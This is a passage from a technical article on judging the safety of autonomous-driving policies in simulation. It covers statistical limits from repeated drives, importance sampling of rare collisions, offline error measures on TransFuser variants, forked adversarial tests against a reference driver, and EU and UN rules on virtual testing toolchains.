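The formula assumes that the drives are independent, and simulated ones often aren't. If the simulation has no randomness, 3,000 repeats of one scene give no more information than one drive. Suppose a tester runs 100 junctions 30 times each with varying traffic, and outcomes at the same junction have a correlation of 0.2. The 3,000 drives then contain about as much information as 440 independent ones, so a clean record supports a limit of about 1 in 150 rather than 1 in 1,000.

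All these limits apply only to the mix of situations in the test. If a policy completes three thousand drives without a collision, but every oncoming driver in them yields, the result puts no limit on its collision rate with drivers who don't yield.

### Sampling rare events

Waiting for rare behaviour to appear by chance wastes most simulation runs. Aich and colleagues' paper on offline metrics cites two alternatives. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures, and rare-event simulation estimates how often failures happen. Importance sampling is a common way to make that estimate. It makes rare behaviour common in the simulator, then corrects the estimate for that change.

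Let $x$ be everything that chance decides in a drive, $p(x)$ its probability in realistic traffic, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. The collision rate is then

$$P(\text{collision}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}}(x)$ is 1 if the drive ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The equation holds as long as $q$ gives some probability to every drive that could end in a collision.

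Suppose one driver in 1,000 refuses to yield, and the policy collides with 40 per cent of those who refuse and with nobody else. The true collision rate is then 1 in 2,500, so 1,000 ordinary simulations have a 67 per cent chance of producing no collision. If the tester makes half of the drivers refuse, about 200 of the 1,000 drives end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $200 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0004$, again 1 in 2,500. Its standard error is about 6 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 625,000 drives to be as precise.

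The estimate can be precise but wrong, because it depends directly on $p$. If one real driver in 100 refuses to yield, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, however small the standard error. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. The estimate also excludes collisions caused by behaviour that the traffic model leaves out, such as a driver waving the car through and then driving on.

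The weights can also become unstable. If the simulator alters a driver's behaviour at each of 100 steps, the ratio $p/q$ is a product of 100 ratios, and a few drives can dominate the result. Altering one choice at the start, such as whether the driver is attentive, avoids this. The tester then also has only one probability to check against observations of real traffic.

### What errors on recorded data can predict

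Closed-loop tests take many drives, so it would help if a quick measure on recorded data could identify dangerous policies first. In October 2025, Aich and colleagues tested how well such measures predict a policy's driving performance in CARLA. They used 82 versions of TransFuser, an imitation-trained policy that combines camera images with laser scans. The versions differed in their inputs, network, length of training, and how much of the network the researchers randomly switched off during the test. The benchmark had 36 routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres.

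| Measure on recorded data | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Action falls in a different broad category from the expert's | 0.22 |
| Error exceeds 10% of the expert's action | 0.56 |
| Error weighted by uncertainty, from dropout | 0.69 |
| Error weighted by uncertainty, from an ensemble | 0.80 |

An earlier study had recommended the top two measures after tests in simpler towns. The best existing measure reached about 0.61. NAVSIM's PDM score also predicted less well than the uncertainty-weighted error. Aich and colleagues suggest that the PDM score's assumptions about other road users are too accommodating.

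Few recorded scenes are dangerous, so an ordinary average error mostly measures easy driving. A weighted error counts mistakes more in scenes where the policy's predictions disagree. To calculate it, researchers run the policy several times on each recorded scene with random parts of its network switched off, a technique called dropout. They then multiply the policy's error by $u^\gamma$, where $u$ is the variance of the predictions and $\gamma$ sets how strongly that variance affects the weight.

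With a correlation of 0.69, the measure accounts for 48 per cent of the variation in driving scores, compared with 37 per cent for the best existing measure. If the 82 versions are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation is 0.56 to 0.79, which includes the existing measure's correlation of about 0.61. But the versions aren't fully independent, since many are the same network at different stages of training or with different parts switched off. The study also optimised the weights that combine several kinds of error, and if it used the same 82 versions to do so, the 0.69 is somewhat too high.

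A confidently wrong policy's predictions barely vary, so weighting its mistakes by its own uncertainty would give the worst ones little weight. But when Aich and colleagues applied one fixed model's uncertainty weights to every version, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that model had trained. The weighting therefore seems to work mainly by identifying difficult scenes, which a developer can find with a separate model.

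The experiments also included small vehicles. In a controlled indoor setting with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, the uncertainty-weighted error had the strongest correlation with every measure of driving. Results were less consistent for a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, where the plain average error predicted the driving score better.

Measures of a policy's error against a recorded driver can't detect overconfidence when the driver took the same risk. If the driver turned in front of a car that yielded, a policy that does the same has no error, however little room the turn left. Weighting the errors doesn't help, because any weight times zero is zero. These measures can rank candidates for closed-loop testing, but a low error doesn't justify skipping it. None of the 82 versions came from offline reinforcement learning, which produces policies that depart from the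 recorded driver on purpose and can have larger errors when they drive better.

### Impossible tests and blocked roads

A sufficiently hostile driver can hit anyone, so a crash in an adversarial test doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the policy. If the oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, for example, the crash shows nothing about the policy. The test should therefore count only crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided, judged from before it began its manoeuvre. Suppose the ego vehicle turns across the path of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. That car needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If its driver notices the ego vehicle only 10 metres away, the crash is unavoidable by then, but the ego vehicle could have prevented it by waiting to turn. Judging avoidability just before the impact would excuse the decision to turn,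 which the test is meant to examine.

Judging the policy from the fork creates the opposite problem, since a vehicle that never moves avoids nearly every crash. A fair standard is a reference driver, human or automated, who receives the same observations as the policy and has to handle every branch, including those in which turning is right. The reference driver must not know which branch is coming, because judging the policy with that knowledge would make ordinary driving look reckless. A branch the reference driver cannot handle can stay in the test as a rare event with a stated probability, but a single crash there is not evidence of overconfidence.

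An overcautious car that waits at a junction for minutes holds up traffic, and impatient drivers may overtake it dangerously. Tests that count only collisions reward a planner that stands still, as the SPLT Transformer often did. A test set therefore needs scenarios in which the oncoming driver has clearly stopped, with a limit on how long the ego vehicle may wait. The tests should also count conflicts that the ego vehicle causes behind it.

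The remaining disagreement is more about values than testing. People who agree on the collision rates and waiting times may still disagree about how many minutes of delay are acceptable to avoid one crash. Forked tests can't settle that, but they show how a given policy trades delay against crashes.

### What regulators require of simulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the European Commission last amended in March 2026, governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles on predefined routes and areas, and of automated parking. It sets criteria for judging a manufacturer's test results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", meaning the simulator and the models and software around it. Manufacturers have to describe how they chose normal, critical and failure scenarios, which tools they used and what counted as acceptable.

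The regulation covers overconfident turns because it lists gap acceptance among the driving tasks and its definition of operational safety includes foreseeable errors by other road users. It defines "unreasonable risk" by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar situations, which supports using a reference driver. But its definition of time to collision assumes constant speeds, so a turn can have an acceptable time to collision and still end in a crash if the other driver accelerates.

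On June 24, 2026, countries at the UN adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, 2026). It requires virtual, track and real-world testing. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with no single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). An amendment listed with the text that went to the June vote requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

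A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles with these systems. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on July 28 and will treat it as adopted unless objections block it within six months of the official notice, so it was still pending in early December. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the draft's main paragraphs on testing, which require manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to show that their tests reasonably cover the conditions the vehicle is designed for. Assessors then judge the simulated, track and road tests together. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

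A separate United Nations regulation, No. 171, covers driver-assistance systems, which need human supervision. It includes an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

The UK's own framework, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. That goal doesn't specify how to judge simulations. Gardner expects the UN rules to help make deployment possible in the UK.

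The UN regulation does not automatically take effect in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and can notify the UN if it finds it cannot do so. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft's test procedures were feasible and whether they conflicted with US standards. NHTSA's *Report to Congress* lists ways to verify and validate simulation models among the agency's research topics, but this places no duty on manufacturers.

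These rules could expose overconfidence but aren't guaranteed to. A credibility check can compare a simulator's braking distances or sensor readings with measurements from a track, but a simulator could match all of them and still contain only drivers who yield. Coverage has a similar weakness, because a manufacturer could list "left turn across an oncoming car" as covered after runs in which the oncoming car always slowed down. None of the paragraphs Foretellix quotes requires testing the same turn with several responses from the other driver, or reporting separate results for cooperative and uncooperative traffic.

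Manufacturers must document their toolchain's limitations, which gives assessors the best starting point for questions. If a manufacturer states that its simulated drivers always brake, an assessor can ask what happens when they don't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed in April 2026 that assessors could request evidence on missing scenarios and vary the initial conditions of tested ones. This would let an assessor ask for a fork at any junction in the manufacturer's test set.
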